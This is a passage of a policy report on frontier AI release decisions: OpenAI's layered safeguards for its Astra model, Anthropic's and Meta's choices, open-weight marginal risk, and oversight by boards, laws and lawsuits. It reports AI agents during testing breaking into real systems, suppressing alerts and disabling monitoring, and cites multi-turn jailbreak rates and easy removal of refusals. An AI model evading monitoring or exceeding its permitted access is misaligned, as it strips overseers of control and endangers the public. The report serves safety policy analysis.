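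According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI accepted that the restriction would also prevent some legitimate work by businesses and public agencies trying to protect themselves. The company warned that the monitors might interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

The fourth layer protects the weights, and it matters most because a thief who obtained them could run the model without the other three layers. OpenAI encrypts Astra's weights, restricts which staff can access them and limits what data can leave its network. Because the weight files are so large, limiting outgoing data can slow a theft enough for security staff to notice. For example, a hypothetical one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to leave through a connection capped at one megabyte a second. OpenAI publishes no figure for how well its weight protection works, so the public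 has less evidence about this layer than about any of the others.

Four private companies also looked for techniques that would unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model less capable. None found one serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, although they could see more of the system than a customer can. OpenAI's own automated search used at least 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, or about 23 years on a single chip. It found new weaknesses, and the company added protections against them. The four companies' result is encouraging but limited, because a public release gives far more people far more time to look for weaknesses.

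### What Anthropic and Meta did

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in May 2025. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had passed the company's threshold for helping people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It released Opus 4 to everyone, with filters aimed at a narrow range of weapons-related requests and stronger protection for the model's weights.

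In April 2026 Anthropic went much further and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The model was the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic offered it to selected organisations for defensive use through Project Glasswing. This was Anthropic's most restrictive decision, although its scaling policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

| Model | Concern | Certainty | Who could use it |
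|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic could not exclude the capability | Everyone, with filters |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cyberattacks | Tests had shown strong ability | Selected organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cyberattacks and unauthorised action | OpenAI judged that the model met the threshold | Everyone, with the strongest cyber functions restricted |

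With Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on knowing its users, whereas OpenAI relies more on distinguishing dangerous requests to Astra from harmless ones. That is difficult when a defender and an attacker ask for the same thing. Knowing the users is safer against misuse, but it leaves a company to choose who gets the protection, and suppliers of industrial equipment complained that Glasswing had left them out.

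Neither approach deals with a model that causes harm inside the company that is testing it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But by then Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations. Anthropic may be right about the models it has in service, but these incidents make its view hard to accept for models during testing.

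Meta reached a "cannot rule out" finding for Muse Spark in April 2026. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model high-risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them, which allowed Meta to release it in its chatbot. In SecureBio's test, the released system refused 98% of the requests it should have refused. But in a more general test, automated attackers that adapted to the model's answers over several messages got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. A high score on a fixed list of requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a persistent attacker.

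### Why releasing weights is a different decision

Refusals are the only one of the four layers that comes with a downloaded model, and users can remove them fairly easily. The developer cannot watch what users do, limit the strongest functions to approved people or withdraw the model later. OpenAI's framework reflects this by requiring the company to reassess a model before publishing its weights, and it says testers should consider what an attacker could achieve by training the model further.

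Reflection reports that its open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. This refusal rate is better than that of comparable open models, and it may stop casual misuse. But it applies to the model as Reflection published it, and provides little evidence about how an altered version would behave.

A developer in this position has to argue mainly from marginal risk. Reflection's planning exercise compared Beam with Kimi K3, a more capable open model, on the reasoning that an attacker who can already download Kimi K3 gains nothing from also having Beam. If that holds, publishing Beam does not increase the danger, however high it already is.

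The argument holds only if the older model is at least as useful to an attacker in every way that matters. The planning exercise was too small to establish this, and Beam scored highest of 13 open models on one of SecureBio's question tests. Cost also matters, because a slightly weaker model can add to the risk if many more people can afford to run it privately. Reflection says Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing that many models of its class need to run.

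### Each release raises the baseline

Better tests would not solve the problem of the moving baseline. Once Beam is public, the next developer can use it as the baseline, so each release can look acceptable even as the total danger grows.

The usual reply is that withholding one model changes little, and there is some evidence for this. Within about a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network, though not the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners.

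Both claims can be true. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models and all plan to publish the weights. If only one holds back, attackers still have four models, so its restraint achieves almost nothing. None of the models is available if all five hold back. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution negligible, although together they are responsible for all of the added risk. A marginal-risk assessment addresses what one company should do if the others won't change, but it is a poor guide to what a government should require of all of them.

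The argument is also much weaker for the first developer to reach a dangerous capability, because nobody else has supplied it yet. Withholding the model delays the danger, perhaps by only a few months. In cybersecurity, defenders can use those months to repair software. The delay probably helps less in biology, because a new vaccine or a stockpile of protective equipment takes longer to produce.

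OpenAI's framework lets it lower its own requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that it remains more protective than the other company. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would slow one, but a company could still weaken its safeguards whenever its least careful rival did, as long as its own stayed slightly stronger.

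### Who can overrule a developer?

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or an appointee makes the decision, and can do so without the group's involvement. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members, so the board is the only body in this process that can block a release against the chief executive's wishes.

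The US government had no formal role in delaying Astra. A White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration "voluntarily", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company writes them and may revise them if it publishes the change and its reasons. It is unclear whether the law covers the rule to halt development. OpenAI keeps a separate document for regulators and describes some practices in the Preparedness Framework as going beyond current law.

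Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can act more directly, by asking a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model and fining one that does not comply. This could stop a company from offering a hosted service in Europe, but it could not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded or prevent an accident during testing in California.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident on 16 November 2026, using an older kind of law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public. According to the complaint, the company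 admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

The suit also bears on the strength of Astra-era monitoring. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the suit cites OpenAI's early October report that agents running inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major AI company had identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Both statements could be accurate and still leave open whether OpenAI's earlier promises misled people, which the court has to decide.

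The fines Bonta seeks are small compared with OpenAI's budget. The law allows $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. A court might instead count the number of people misled, for instance, and reach a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The orders he seeks on how OpenAI develops its models could matter more than the money, since they would let a judge overrule the company. But a lawsuit takes time and usually begins after something has gone wrong, so it is a poor defence against irreversible harm.

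Several proposals that autumn would have let the government act earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. By comparison, OpenAI took 27 days from its first warning about Astra to the public release, and had restarted a large training run by day 21.

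David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new competitors can, and limits on open-weight models would remove free alternatives to the products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. But the rules could still reduce the risk. The plan would also give the government power over Anthropic's own training, which a company seeking only an advantage might not offer. Much depends on which developers the rules cover and whether the evaluators are independent of the companies they inspect.

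An agreement among the companies to slow down also carries a legal risk. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit gives a cautious company a reason to avoid the collective restraint that the example of the five developers requires. A law requiring a slowdown would avoid this problem.

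### Defences outside the model

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses, which makes them especially valuable against open-weight models. OpenAI's framework includes one such measure, committing the company to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness if a model becomes Critical in biology. Astra's biology rating is only High, but OpenAI has begun preparing for Critical and has brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to discuss it.

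Screening of DNA orders is the best-known example. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is before they send it. Many already do this voluntarily. A legal requirement would cover the rest, but only in the country that passed it. The forecasters who expected safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added biological risk assumed both compulsory screening and protections on the models, so a country with only one of these should expect a smaller benefit. Screening also has to keep up with biological design tools, which can produce sequences that are not on any list.

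In cybersecurity, the equivalent is to repair software before attackers find its flaws. With approved defensive access, Astra completed all of OpenAI's test tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws. OpenAI reported the new flaws that Astra found during testing to the software's maintainers. Getting reported flaws fixed is harder. The security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

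Some of the other flaws may be under repair, and not all of them are dangerous. But the count suggests that the months gained by restricting a model help much less if software maintainers cannot keep pace. Many are volunteers or small teams, and a model that finds flaws faster gives them more work. Paying for maintainers, and for staff to install the fixes at hospitals and waterworks, might therefore do more good than delaying the next model further. Water treatment plants cannot install fixes quickly, so they would still depend more on manual controls and on keeping equipment off the internet.
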